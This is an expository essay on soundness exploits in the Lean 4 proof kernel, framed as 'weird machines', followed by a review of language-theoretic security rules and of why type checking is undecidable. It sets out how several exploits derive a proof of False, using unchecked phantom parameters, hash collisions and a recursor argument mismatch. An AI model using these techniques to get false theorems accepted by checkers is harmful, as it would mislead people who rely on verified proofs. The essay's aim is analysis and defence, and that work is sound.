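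Now suppose the container is not a list but a type `Box`, whose second parameter is phantom, meaning a label that its constructors never use. If the definition of a type `E` contains `Box E t`, where `t` is the label, the kernel makes the auxiliary type by copying the constructors of `Box` and substituting `E` for the contents and `t` for the label. Since the constructors never use the label, `t` doesn't appear in the auxiliary type, and the kernel finds nothing wrong when it checks that type. The translated definition of `E` then enters the environment with `t` still in it, unchecked. De Moura identifies this as the cause of bug #14576.

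An unchecked label is harmless if it happens to be well typed, but the label in the exploit is not. Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"* preserves the bad declaration in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of test files for Lean checkers. The label contains a malformed projection. A projection extracts a numbered field from a structure, which is a record with fixed fields, but this one extracts a field of a structure `C` from a value of an unrelated structure `W`. The test's description calls the projection "merely the payload", since the actual fault is that the kernel never checks the label.

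The payload also relies on a hash collision. To speed up comparisons, the kernel stores a hash code with every expression, which is a number computed from the expression's contents. Different expressions occasionally have the same code. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026), the advisory that Openwall carried, describes two Boolean constants padded until their codes collide. As a result, the type the kernel assigns to a term no longer matches the term's meaning. Security engineers call this type confusion, a familiar class of fault in web browsers.

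A standard way to turn a type confusion into a proof of False is to make the kernel treat `true` and `false` as the same value. One then defines a predicate that computes to True when given `true` and to False when given `false`. The kernel will accept the trivial proof of True as a proof of False, because it treats the predicate's two results as equal.

The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive integer and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. The "disproof" needs only a proof of False, not a number for which the conjecture fails. Brossard's demonstration proves that 0 = 1, with kernel checking at its strictest setting and no axioms. It uses neither `unsafeCast` nor a tampered .olean file, so the precautions that dealt with Hanson's exploit do not work against it.

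Like Hanson's number, the bad declaration has to come from a metaprogram. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* tested the same declaration as ordinary source code and found that it fails before it reaches the kernel, because Lean's elaborator does check the label. Some people therefore suggested restricting metaprograms. De Moura rejected this because an attacker can bypass the elaborator anyway, and soundness cannot depend on an untrusted component to avoid building bad terms.

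Exporting the proof does not stop the exploit either. An ill-typed projection is ordinary syntax, so the export file records it and the checker reads it back unchanged. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.2 (2026), the exploit works even through comparator. Kumar's file also got past the external checker nanoda, because of an unrelated bug.

Kumar published the file on 25 July 2026. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of False and reported the bug. De Moura and his colleagues pushed a fix an hour later, Breitner reviewed it, and the release notes for the corrected version are dated the same day. The fault was much older, and Brossard lists every version of Lean 4 up to 4.31.0 as affected.

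Both exploits used features that Lean 4 added to the kernel for speed. Hanson used large-number arithmetic, and Kumar's file used nested inductive types and primitive projections. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), a paper about a Lean checker written in Lean, nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, which lacked these features, in its entire release history. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, objects to having inductive types in a kernel at all. Isabelle, which he helped create, constructs them from more basic principles outside its kernel, where a mistake in the construction cannot make the logic inconsistent.

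### Three levels of weird state

The two exploits corrupt different things, and a third kind of fault lies between them.

At the lowest level, memory contains an object that represents nothing. GasStationManager asked in the January thread how to define a malformed object, and Böving proposed that an object is well formed if a program in the safe part of Lean could have built it with the language's constructors. Hanson's number fails this test, and so would an expression with a pointer into the wrong region. An attacker may not need an unsafe cast to cause such damage, because Lean's runtime is ordinary software that can have bugs. *who watches the watchers* describes an overnight run in which Claude tested a verified compression library written in Lean on more than 105 million inputs and found a buffer overflow in the runtime.

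At the middle level, every object is a genuine number or expression, but some property the kernel relies on does not hold. Böving's example is a forged hash code. The kernel relies on the hash code stored with an expression matching its contents, and uses that code when checking equality. If an attacker could attach a different code, the kernel might give a wrong answer about two genuine expressions. In January Böving was almost willing to bet that somebody could build such an expression and make it do "something funny".

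Bug #14576 is at the highest level, the logic. The environment contains a term that breaks the typing rules, and the kernel treats it as checked, even though the objects in memory are well formed and their hash codes are correct.

Exporting a proof to text removes malformed numbers and forged hash codes, because the program that reads the export file builds every object afresh and calculates the hash codes itself. Ill-typed terms survive. Lean's release notes similarly distinguish soundness bugs that need a malicious metaprogram in the kernel's own process from those that survive export. Patrick Hulin found a bug of the first kind, with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, a few days before the Collatz file appeared. The notes for Lean 4.32.1 (2026) played it down, on the grounds that a metaprogram running there already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

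The division is not quite this neat, because the middle level can also fail without forgery. A kernel can corrupt its own records while processing a well-formed file, and exporting the proof then only carries the attack into a fresh process. One such bug was found in the summer of 2026, in the kernel's record of which terms are equal.

### Is a soundness bug a weird machine?

The argument that it is has four premises:

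1. The kernel has an intended machine, whose states are the environments in which every declaration obeys Lean's rules.
2. A soundness bug takes the running kernel into a state that represents no such environment.
3. The kernel does not detect this, and goes on applying its usual steps to whatever input comes next.
4. The attacker's input selects those steps, and some selection ends with the kernel accepting a false theorem.

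If all four hold, the attacker's file is a program for a weird machine.

The first premise is the weakest because it requires rules that exist independently of the kernel, and Lean's rules are still unsettled in some edge cases. While reviewing the fix for #14576, Arthur Adjedj raised a related declaration, in which a nested type uses its parameter inconsistently. According to Lean's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"*, nobody knows how to derive False from this declaration, and it is not settled whether a checker should accept it, so the test allows either verdict. For a declaration like this, there is no fact yet about whether the resulting state is weird.

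The rules themselves could also be inconsistent. In that case a proof of False would be a legitimate derivation, and a kernel that accepted it would be running as intended. This would be an ordinary soundness bug, but not a weird machine in Dullien's sense. *Lean4Lean* cites a 2019 proof by Mario Carneiro that Lean's theory is consistent if a strong form of set theory is, so an inconsistency is unlikely. De Moura accordingly insists that #14576 was an implementation bug that left the theory intact. Still, the weird-machine argument covers only soundness bugs in which a kernel departs from a consistent theory.

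Given such a theory, the second premise follows almost immediately. If no permitted environment contains a proof of False and the kernel's environment does, the kernel has left the intended machine. The exploits support the third premise, since the kernel did not stop or report an error in either case.

The fourth premise is true but may be trivial. A sceptic could accept all four premises and still doubt that the term "weird machine" is useful. Once a checker has accepted False, any theorem is one step away, so the supposed computer has only one useful instruction. The sceptic could say that the word "bug" covers this and that no theory of programming is needed. Hanson's exploit supports the sceptic, because it needs only two comparisons after the bad number arrives. A proof checker has no further protections once it has accepted False, whereas an attacker who has corrupted some of a browser's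 memory may still have to defeat several more protections before gaining anything.

### From a small flaw to False

Many kernel flaws do not produce a proof of False directly, so somebody has to construct one. The sceptic is right about everything that happens after that.

The equality bug is the best example. To avoid repeating work, the kernel cached terms it had found to be definitionally equal and chained the results, so if A equalled B and B equalled C, it took A and C to be equal. But in Lean, a direct comparison of A with C can fail even when the other two comparisons succeed. The kernel consulted the cache only if two terms had the same hash code, so a rare hash collision could make it call two terms equal that it would otherwise have called different. This flaw doesn't by itself prove anything false, and a busy developer might reasonably have given it low priority.

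Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* records how to derive False from there. The attacker builds three functions, A, B and C, for which the comparisons behave in this way, and pads them with constants chosen to make the hash codes collide. The kernel goes over a definition more than once as it generates the recursor, and each time it creates new names for temporary variables, which affect the hash codes. The attacker must therefore choose constants that collide under the names from one pass but not under those from another. The same check then returns yes in the first pass and no in the second.

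The attacker next writes a type expression that simplifies only if the kernel treats A and C as equal, which turns the flaw into a conditional, and uses it as the type of a constructor argument. In one pass the argument belongs to the type being defined, so the kernel provides an induction hypothesis for it, but in the other pass it doesn't, so the kernel omits the hypothesis. The resulting recursor has a case that expects four arguments and a computation rule that supplies three. When the rule runs, the next argument takes the place of the missing hypothesis.

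If the attacker arranges the arguments suitably, this slip makes a proposition compute to the type of Booleans. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so `true` and `false` become equal, and the attacker can prove False. The official kernel still accepted this file at version 4.33.0, after the repair for the Collatz exploit. It rebuilt the broken recursor when it replayed the export.

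This is exploit programming as Bratus and colleagues describe it. The exploit depends on hash codes and the names of temporary variables, which are not part of any logic. Deriving a contradiction from a bad rule also takes ingenuity, but it uses only the rules of the logic. Kernels that independently construct the recursor reject the file, although they implement the same theory.

The flaw also supports more than one program, since Lean's release notes report that an OpenAI agent produced two distinct exploits from it. The other exploit, in Lean's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"*, does not involve the number of arguments. Because Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as equal, it has to forbid extracting data from them, or two equal proofs could yield different data. The exploit uses the unreliable comparison to build a type that counts as a proposition in one context and not in another, then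 wraps `true` and `false` in values of this type. When the kernel compares the wrapped values, it treats them as proofs and accepts them as equal. When it checks whether extraction is allowed, it does not identify the type as a proposition, so the exploit can extract `true` and `false`, which the kernel now accepts as equal.

The concept of a weird machine adds to that of a bug by explaining why failing to find a route from a flaw to False is weak evidence that none exists. Dullien could prove that his flat-array server was safe against a single flipped bit because he could analyse every state the attacker might reach. Nobody has a similar analysis for a kernel with a slightly wrong equality test, where the attacker can choose any definitions. The concept doesn't, however, provide a method for finding flaws or determining whether a particular flaw leads to False.

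Reading the exploits as weird machines also affects how one repairs a kernel. If the developers block the kind of data extraction that the second exploit needs, they remove one of the attacker's instructions, but the kernel can still reach the state in which that instruction was useful. In Lean's *Test "proj-of-subst-prop"*, a related exploit proves False without using the cache, so repairing the cache alone would not stop it, but a stricter rule about extraction does. Lean's *Test "rec-of-subst-prop"* begins with the same two steps and then extracts the hidden data through the recursor, which the stricter rule does not cover.

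## The design rules of language-theoretic security

Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, tries to keep programs out of weird states by controlling what input they accept, rather than blocking the routes from a weird state to False one at a time.

In 2005 Meredith Patterson worked on SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a fragment of a database query into a web form and the website pastes it into its own query. Most developers defended against it by searching the text for suspicious patterns. Patterson and Robert Hansen proposed defining the few kinds of query a site needs and generating a parser that accepts those and rejects everything else. In 2009 Patterson and Len Sassaman began turning this idea into a general theory. Sassaman died in July 2011, and the founding papers came out that winter.

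Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues argue in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* that nobody can, in practice, secure a system whose valid inputs are hard to parse. They attribute many vulnerabilities to input languages that are more powerful than the job requires, or that nobody defined. In either case, programmers scatter checks through the code, and together the checks don't define which inputs are valid.

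### Languages and the machines that recognize them

In formal language theory, a language is a set of strings and a grammar is a finite set of rules that generates it. In the 1950s, Noam Chomsky ranked languages by the kind of rules their grammars need, which also ranks the machines that can recognize them. The version below adds the deterministic context-free languages, which matter most to LangSec. Each level includes the ones above it.

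| Level | Example | What recognizes it |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Dates written as 2026-12-05 | A machine with a fixed number of states |
| Deterministic context-free | Brackets that balance, however deeply nested | The same with a stack, and never more than one possible move |
| Context-free | Strings of *a*s and *b*s that read the same backwards | A stack machine that may guess, here where the middle is |
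| Context-sensitive | Some *a*s, then as many *b*s, then as many *c*s | A machine with memory in proportion to the input |
| Recursively enumerable | Programs that eventually halt | A general computer, which may run forever |

LangSec relies on two results about this hierarchy. The first is that for some recursively enumerable languages, no algorithm can always decide whether a given string belongs to the language. The set of programs that halt is one such language. Running a program that halts will eventually show that it does, but no algorithm can identify every program that doesn't. Any input check for an undecidable language must therefore sometimes give a wrong answer or none at all.

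A format's level depends on what counts as valid. For example, a PDF file may contain JavaScript, as Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith point out in *Seventy Years of Parsing* (2026). A checker can decide whether the script is grammatical, but not, in general, whether it will run without error.

The other result concerns equivalence, the question of whether two grammars generate the same language. A simple test for regular languages runs the two grammars' finite automata side by side and looks for a reachable pair of states in which one accepts and the other rejects. There are finitely many pairs, so the search ends. This method does not work for deterministic context-free languages, whose automata have a stack that can grow without limit, but Géraud Sénizergues found a much harder method that does.

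No general method can decide whether two context-free grammars generate the same language. Given any program, one can write a context-free grammar that generates every string except a complete record of that program running to a halt. This grammar generates all strings exactly when the program never halts, so such a method would solve the halting problem.

Two programs that read the same format need to agree on both whether an input is valid and what it means. The expression 8 − 3 − 2 equals 3 if a parser groups it from the left and 7 if it groups from the right. Lucas and colleagues note that an algorithm can decide whether two context-free grammars give every string the same structure, although no algorithm can decide in general whether they accept the same strings.

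The founding papers are sometimes careless about where the boundary lies. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) equates unambiguous grammars with deterministic ones. But even-length palindromes have an unambiguous grammar, and no deterministic pushdown automaton can recognize them because it can't detect the middle of the string. A page of LangSec slogans urges designers to use "context free or regular" protocols, although the equivalence result covers only deterministic context-free languages. These results also concern grammars, so they help with a real parser only if someone derives its code from a grammar or proves that the code matches one.

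### The four rules

LangSec's advice comes down to four rules:

1. Make the input language as simple as the task allows.
2. Recognize the whole input before using any of it.
3. Make every reader give an input the same meaning.
4. Do not tolerate malformed input.

The first rule is to treat computing power as a privilege and grant it as sparingly as access to files. A format that doesn't need nesting should be regular. For formats that do, *The Seven Turrets of Babel* (Momot, Bratus and colleagues, 2016) recommends a grammar no more powerful than deterministic context-free. Its rule of thumb is that an element's validity may depend on the structure that contains it, but not on something elsewhere in the document.

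Their warning example is Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose contracts are programs in a Turing-complete language. In 2016 somebody used a valid contract to drain an investment fund called The DAO. Ethereum charged a fee for each operation, which limited how long a contract could run but not what it could do.

The second rule calls for a recognizer, a component that accepts or rejects the input before any other code touches it. Its opposite is a shotgun parser, code that scatters input checks through the processing, so that unchecked data gets used. By the time a late check fails, the program has already acted on bad input and may be in a state its author never considered. (The toy checker that accepted circular proofs did this when it used a line to justify itself.)

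Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, shows that one missing check can expose a server's memory. A computer could send a short "heartbeat" message containing some data and a number giving the data's length, and the server would send the data back. The record around the message also had a length. *Curing the Vulnerable Parser* (Bratus, Hermerschmidt et al., 2017) explains that OpenSSL never checked that the two lengths agreed. An attacker could send a four-byte message that gave its data's length as 65,535 bytes, and the server would return that many bytes from its own memory. A recognizer would have compared the lengths before any code used either.

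The third rule is about parser differentials, in which two programs interpret the same input differently. In 2009 Dan Kaminsky, Patterson and Sassaman looked for them in the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. One test certificate listed four names: an attacker's site, two banks and a wildcard. OpenSSL reported only the first name. Internet Explorer accepted the certificate for both banks, and Firefox accepted it for every site. An authority that checked only the first name could therefore sign a certificate that let the attacker impersonate a bank, even if no program crashed or corrupted its memory.

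The fourth rule contradicts one of the best-known principles of internet engineering. In the TCP specification, Jon Postel advised programmers to "be liberal in what you accept from others". This helped early networks work together despite their mistakes. But each program tolerates different mistakes, so in practice each accepts its own language, which also breaks the third rule.

Repairing bad input can also create a vulnerability. A filter in Internet Explorer 8 rewrote suspicious parts of web pages and made some safe pages vulnerable. Momot and colleagues therefore advise rejecting the entire input. If a program must support a buggy client, its developers should add that client's messages to the specification, so that everybody knows what the program accepts. Strict programs are at a commercial disadvantage, because users may blame them for refusing files that their competitors open.

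Momot and colleagues list seven errors, each with real examples. The last column gives the rule that each breaks most directly.

| Error | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Shotgun parsing | The web framework Rails passed on file paths without filtering out dots, so attackers could reach other directories | 2 |
| Input-handling code with unnecessary power | The search engine Elasticsearch accepted queries in a general programming language and tried to filter out the dangerous ones | 1 |
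| Language beyond deterministic context-free | Images could move the position at which Adobe Reader wrote pixels, even to outside the image | 1 |
| Differing interpretations | Android's signature checker and its installer read different contents from the same package | 3 |
| Incomplete specification | An old encryption standard barely explained when part of a key could travel unencrypted | All |
| Field with two purposes | In a protocol for setting clocks, the number that selected a key could also mean "no authentication required" | 3 |
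| Processing invalid input | Heartbleed | 4 |

### Evidence from ordinary software

Input handling is a large source of vulnerabilities. In her keynote at LangSec 2021, the field's annual workshop, Kathleen Fisher cited an estimate by the US defence research agency DARPA that 80% of the vulnerabilities in the main public database involve failures of input validation. The estimate shows how much the rules could prevent, but it doesn't measure how well they work in practice.

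Momot and colleagues read the reports of all 47 OpenSSL vulnerabilities from January 2015 to June 2016 and judged that avoiding the seven errors would have prevented 35 of them. They attributed 13 to shotgun parsing and 11 to processing invalid input. The 12 they thought would have remained were mostly flaws in the cryptography or in concurrent code.

The estimate comes from the approach's advocates, who made it with hindsight, and the categories overlap. Their taxonomy classes Heartbleed as processing invalid input, while *Curing the Vulnerable Parser*, which has several of the same authors, attributes it to using data before checking is complete. The advocates traced none of the 47 to a language beyond deterministic context-free. The survey therefore supports recognizing and rejecting bad input, but does not directly support restricting formats to the lower levels of the hierarchy.

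The evidence that simpler formats are safer is only suggestive. In 2017 Bratus and colleagues counted 850 published vulnerabilities related to XML, a document format, and 96 related to JSON, a simpler one. They suggest the difference may come from XML's entities, which a parser must expand, and sometimes fetch from another computer, before it can finish validating the document. But only 216 of the XML vulnerabilities involved fetching external entities, and without them XML still has more than six times as many as JSON. XML is also older, and the count doesn't adjust for how much software uses each format.

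*What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate* (Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2021) reviews exploits that made the news in the summer of 2020. Three of the flaws were simple failures to reject bad input. Two were in Treck, a networking library used in hundreds of millions of devices, and a recognizer would have stopped them. The third was in a communications module that blocked forbidden file paths but allowed them if the attacker typed two slashes instead of one.

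In five other cases the input was valid. In one, a photograph made Android phones restart endlessly when used as wallpaper, because converting one pixel's colours produced a number that was too large. Another, SigRed, affected Microsoft's software for looking up internet names. An attacker could use compression to build a valid record whose length did not fit in the 16-bit number the program used to store it, so the program set aside too little memory. Checking these inputs against the official format would not have prevented the failures. The developers had to either fix the code or narrow the format to what the code could handle.

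The best evidence that the approach is practical comes from Windows. Microsoft Research's *EverParse* describes a tool that generates a C parser from a description of a message format, with a machine-checked proof that the parser stays within its memory, accepts exactly the messages described, and reads each byte at most once. The last property prevents a sender who can still change the message in memory from supplying one value when the parser checks it and another when the value is used.

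Microsoft uses EverParse in the component that passes network packets to and from virtual machines. The team described over a hundred kinds of message, and EverParse generated about 30,000 lines of C from those descriptions. They noticed no loss of speed, and in a few places they could delete older checks that had become redundant.

EverParse doesn't follow the rules exactly, though. Its formats include length fields, which classic context-free grammars can't express. It also checks packets layer by layer, because checking each packet in full first would have delayed processing. Each layer's code therefore starts running before the recognizer has checked the rest of the packet. EverParse's success is stronger evidence for exact definitions and verified recognizers than for simple languages and full recognition.

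*CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026) follows the rules more closely. It presents a language in which software agents send each other messages and can define new message types for each other. The language remains deterministic context-free whatever the agents add. O'Connor proved this in Lean, along with the correctness of a parser. A separate parser written for speed takes 78 nanoseconds to parse a simple message and 386 to take it through every check. Accepting a definition of new message types takes about a microsecond, which is negligible next to the time a message spends on a network. But the proofs cover only the Lean parser, and O'Connor relies on testing to check that the faster one agrees with it. There are also no timings for a conventional parser doing the same job, so we can't tell how much time the rules themselves add.

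Other work from the same workshop deals with existing programs. In the abstracts of LangSec (2026), Brady and Smith say the overhead of validating input at every function boundary deters developers from adopting LangSec. Their tool looks for the smallest set of places that need a parser, since a function can rely on an earlier check if the previous function passes the value on unchanged. Applegate and Kellas compared Python's three built-in readers for pickle, a format people often use to store machine-learning models, and found 14 new discrepancies. Four of them could get malicious files past security scanners, so parser differentials are still a security problem 17 years after the certificate attacks.

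Nobody seems to have had comparable teams build the same software with and without the rules, then had the same attackers try to break both. Microsoft Research reports proofs and speed, but not how many vulnerabilities the component had before and after. Ali and colleagues knew of no studies of whether ordinary programmers can use the parsing tools, and they saw little adoption. For now, the case for the rules rests on plausible mechanisms, judgements about old bugs and a few successful projects by experts.

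### Formats that no context-free grammar describes

The most obvious objection to the first rule is that real formats break it. Lucas and colleagues classify eleven common formats and protocols, and only two, JSON and web addresses, are context-free. Most of the others have length fields. To check that a number is followed by that many bytes, a parser has to interpret the number and count the bytes, which a stack machine can't do in general. Sassaman and colleagues conceded in 2011 that this makes most network protocols at least context-sensitive. Momot and colleagues recommend Protocol Buffers as a way to stay within the limit, but the newer classification by Lucas and colleagues puts even that format outside it.

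A 32-bit length field allows only finitely many messages, and every finite language is regular, although a finite-state machine for such a format would need far too many states to be practical. These formats are dangerous because people can't reason reliably about the code, not because they are literally undecidable.

LangSec's supporters have better replies. Momot and colleagues maintain that designers of new formats almost never need to go beyond deterministic context-free languages. LangSec's 2026 call for papers recommends filtering old formats down to safe subsets. A program can verify checksums after parsing, provided the grammar specifies where they are. Theorists have also defined new classes of languages that fit practical formats better. One of them, the calc-regular languages, adds length fields to regular expressions, and a program can still recognize these languages in time proportional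 to the input's length.

When EverParse's developers reorganize a format description, they prove that the old and new versions mean the same. Grammar equivalence is undecidable in general, so no single method works for every pair of grammars, but developers can still prove that two particular grammars agree. The limit at deterministic context-free languages is therefore a sensible default for teams without a proof assistant, but security is still possible beyond it, contrary to some of the slogans.

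### Attacks that use valid input

The objection that exploits often start after parsing is harder to answer. Sassaman and colleagues grant that insecurity "does not stop at input handling" and claim only that a correct parser leaves attackers much less to exploit. Ali and colleagues add that LangSec can't prevent errors such as using memory after releasing it, unless invalid input triggers them.

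*Strings Considered Harmful* (Poll, 2018) describes a large class of such attacks. In SQL injection, the database may parse and run the query correctly, but the fault is that an attacker could get the website to forward it. Momot and colleagues count injection as shotgun parsing because nothing checked the user's text against what the website needed. Patterson and Hansen's defence applies this principle by giving the database a smaller language for that particular website.

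The idea can also apply to a program's internal data. Some of the Treck flaws arose when valid packets led the library to build an internal record whose total length did not match the lengths of its parts. Ali and colleagues suggest treating the set of correct internal records as a language too, and checking that a record belongs to it before using the record. Programmers already call such a condition an invariant, and have long known that they should preserve it.

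The 2026 call for papers goes furthest, describing input validation as "not essentially different from program verification". If the input language includes every requirement a program has, then every attack uses invalid input by definition. But this makes the first rule difficult to follow, because each extra requirement can make membership harder to decide. The DAO's contracts were easy to parse, but no algorithm could have decided in general which of them would steal. O'Connor limits what CBCL can check so that checking takes little computation. CBCL cannot add up the items on an invoice or check that a reply belongs to an earlier conversation, so application code has to do this, and CBCL's proofs don't cover that code.

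## What language a proof checker recognizes

A program that accepts some files and rejects all others defines a formal language, the set of files it accepts. For an external checker, the intended language is the set of export files that contain only correct proofs. LangSec's first rule is to keep the input language as simple as the task allows. Most requirements for a valid export file are simple to check, but the correctness of the proofs is not.

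### Four layers of a proof file

An export file does not write out a proof term as one long formula. Each part of each term gets its own numbered entry, and entries refer to each other by number. Here are three lines in the exporter's older text format, from Reservoir's *A simple declaration exporter for Lean 4*, a page in Lean's package directory:

```
1 #NS 0 Prod
0 #EV 0
1 #EJ 1 1 0
```

The first line defines name 1 as `Prod`, Lean's type of pairs. The second defines expression 0 as the innermost bound variable, and the third defines expression 1 as the second component of that variable (field 1, counting from 0). Current versions write one JSON object per line instead, but they still link entries by number. The files are long, partly because they include every definition the theorem depends on. In Breitner's thread *Lean Kernel Arena* (2026), James Hanson reported 572 lines for a theorem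 about addition proved by a single appeal to reflexivity.

A file of correct proofs must pass four layers of checks. The table describes the machine each layer needs and shows versions of the example that pass one layer but fail the next.

| Layer | What recognizes it | Passes this layer, fails the next |
|---|---|---|
| Valid bytes and JSON | A stack machine with never more than one possible move | The last number is 900, but no line defines expression 900 |
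| References that resolve | A machine with memory in proportion to the input | A theorem gives expression 1 as its whole proof, so the variable has no binder |
| Correctly scoped variables | The same | A function binds the variable but declares it a number, and numbers have no second component |
| Well-typed terms | A general computer, which may run forever | |

Breitner expects people who write checkers to use an existing JSON parser for the first layer and then translate its output into expressions. JSON allows brackets to nest to any depth, but export files need little nesting because the numbers encode the tree structure.

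That moves the difficulty into the second layer, which is no longer context-free. A reference may point to any earlier line, and a stack machine cannot look one up without discarding everything stored since. Export files therefore break Momot and colleagues' rule of thumb that an element's validity should not depend on other parts of the document. In practice the check is easy, because a program can keep a table of the entries so far. A similar table of declared names lets it reject a theorem that cites itself, which the toy checker wrongly accepted.

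For the third layer, Lean writes a variable as the number of binders between it and its own binder, so 0 refers to the nearest binder. A program can calculate how many enclosing binders each entry needs. Variable *n* needs *n* + 1. An application needs the larger of its two parts' counts. A function needs the larger of its argument type's count and one less than its body's count. The type and proof of a finished theorem must both need none. Since entries refer back to earlier ones, one pass through the file is enough.

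These three layers are no harder to parse than the network formats with length fields that EverParse already handles. A recognizer for them always finishes quickly.

### Checking types means computing

The proof by reflexivity that 2 + 2 = 4 has the same shape as the faulty proof by reflexivity that 2 + 2 = 5. The kernel has to evaluate 2 + 2 to tell them apart.

There is no useful limit on how much evaluation a short proof can require. A few lines of Lean define the Ackermann function, a standard example of very fast growth. Its value at (4, 3) is 2^(2^65536) − 3, and the number of digits in that value is itself a number with almost 20,000 digits. A short proof that the value is odd can simply tell the kernel to evaluate the claim. The proof is correct under Lean's rules, since the evaluation would eventually return true, but no computer could carry it out. A language can therefore be impossible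 to recognize in practice even if every computation in it eventually ends.

Checking time also depends on the kernel's order of evaluation. In the Lean Kernel Arena, one valid test file of 65 kilobytes takes the official kernel 14.5 seconds, nearly 40 times as long as it spends on a 3.6-megabyte export of Lean's basic definitions. Rpylean, a checker written in Python, checks the same 65-kilobyte file in about 1.4 milliseconds. On a closely related file of almost the same size, rpylean times out, while the official kernel again takes 14.5 seconds.

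This breaks two of LangSec's assumptions. One is that recognizing input is a smaller and safer job than using it, so a simple recognizer can protect a complicated program. A proof checker only recognizes proofs, so the recognizer is itself the complicated program that needs protection.

The other assumption is that a program can recognize the whole input before using any of it. To check the tenth declaration in a file, the kernel has to unfold definitions and run recursors from the first nine. Each accepted declaration changes which declarations the kernel will accept next, whereas the grammar of a network packet stays the same throughout.

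### Why Lean's definitional equality is undecidable

In his 2019 thesis, Mario Carneiro showed that no algorithm can always decide whether two terms are definitionally equal under Lean's rules. In his talk on *Lean4Lean*, he explains how the proof combines two features of Lean.

The first is proof irrelevance, the rule that any two proofs of the same proposition are equal. The second is a kind of recursion that uses proofs to show that it ends. In Lean, an element *x* is accessible under a relation if everything below *x* is accessible, which rules out descending from *x* forever. The only constructor for accessibility proofs, `Acc.intro`, combines the proofs for everything below *x* into a proof for *x*. A function defined at *x* may therefore call itself on anything below *x*, passing along the matching proof.

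The basic evaluation rule lets the function take a step only if its accessibility proof visibly starts with `Acc.intro`. But one can take any such proof apart and rebuild it with `Acc.intro`, and by proof irrelevance the rebuilt proof equals the original. The full rules therefore always let the function take another step, even if its "proof" is only an assumption.

Now let the relation be "greater than", so that descending means counting up. It is false that 0 is accessible, because one can count up forever, but a theorem may still assume it. Take any computer program M and define, under this assumption:

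```
f(n) = f(n + 1)   if M is still running after n steps
f(n) = 0          otherwise
```

For each *n*, a finite computation determines which line applies. If M halts, *f*(0) unfolds to *f*(1), *f*(2) and so on until it reaches 0; otherwise it never reaches 0. So *f*(0) and 0 are definitionally equal exactly when M halts, and an algorithm that decided definitional equality would solve the halting problem.

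The theorem that *f*(0) = 0 under this assumption is true in either case, because anything follows from a false assumption. But no algorithm can always decide whether "by reflexivity" is a correct proof of it. A program that tries every possible derivation will eventually confirm a correct proof, so the language is still recursively enumerable, but the search may never end if the proof is incorrect.

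A file can also make Lean compute forever without assuming anything false. The paper on *Lean4Lean* gives a proof, constructed by Thierry Coquand and Andreas Abel in a few lines, whose evaluation never ends. Carneiro uses it to prove a simple inductive proposition, then defines a number by recursion on the resulting proof. The recursion can only return 1, but the kernel runs forever when it tries to confirm this, because it must first evaluate that proof.

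Lean's kernel therefore only approximates the full rules. It does not automatically rebuild stuck proofs, so it misses some equalities, but every equality it finds is supposed to hold under the full rules. Time and depth limits stop many runaway computations, although some parts of the kernel lack them. Carneiro's checker stops after 1,000 nested calls among its main functions. That limit was high enough to check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library.

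### Equal to the same thing, but not to each other

One consequence is that the kernel can accept *a* = *b* and *b* = *c* but reject *a* = *c*. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "corner-cases/alg-conv-trans-acc"* contains an example. It uses the ordinary relation "less than", a recursive function `f`, and an assumption `h` that 1 is accessible. In outline, the three terms are:

```
a    f 1 h
b    f 1 (h, taken apart and rebuilt with Acc.intro)
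c    the result of running b for one step, which moves down to 0
```

The terms *a* and *b* differ only in their proofs, so proof irrelevance makes them equal. In *b* the constructor is visible, so `f` can take a step, which gives *c*. To compare *a* with *c*, the kernel would have to construct *b* itself. The evaluation rules don't produce *b*, because they cannot simplify *a* any further. A kernel that rebuilt every stuck proof would never finish here, because each step makes the term larger.

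Version 4.35.0 of Lean's official kernel accepts the first two equations and rejects the third, according to its Lean Kernel Arena results page, *Checker "official"*. No other checker in the Arena accepts the third either. The Lean reference manual describes definitional equality as "reflexive and symmetric, but not transitive".

Users can still prove that *a* = *c*. Equality as a proposition is transitive in Lean, so they can prove the first two equations by reflexivity and combine them with the transitivity theorem. They can also write *b* into the proof as an annotation, as in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "corner-cases/subject-reduction-redex"*, so that the kernel never has to compare *a* with *c*. But one ordinary simplification step removes the annotation, and the kernel rejects the simplified term. A tool that simplified proofs before they were checked could therefore make a valid file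 invalid, even if every simplification was correct.

People rarely run into this, and it can be hard to trigger deliberately. In *Is defeq transitive?* (2024), Daniel Weber posted an attempt to reproduce Carneiro's example and asked what was wrong with it.

### No complete specification

No document specifies exactly which approximation a new checker should implement. The export format has a written specification, according to *Export format* in Type Checking in Lean 4, but a format specification doesn't define which terms are well typed. The rest of that guide describes the kernel informally. Carneiro has stated Lean's typing rules formally, but acknowledges in *Lean4Lean* that the constraints needed for inductive types are "not yet pinned down".

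Some of the theory behind the rules is also unsettled. In *unique typing* (2018), Carneiro announced an informal proof that a term can have only one type, up to definitional equality. He later found an error in the proof, so the claim is a conjecture again. Lean's consistency does not depend on the claim, but Carneiro needs some form of it to prove his checker correct.

That leaves the official kernel, a C++ program, as the main authority. Breitner asked in February 2026 whether the specification was simply that kernel, "including all possible incompletenesses or other strange corner case behavior". The month before, a small disagreement had come up between the official kernel and the external checker nanoda, which accepted declarations labelled as theorems even though their statements were not propositions. The official kernel rejected them. Hanson doubted that this mattered for soundness.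 Breitner agreed that nobody could prove False with it, but thought checkers should follow the official kernel because they had little else to go by. Nanoda's author added the check.

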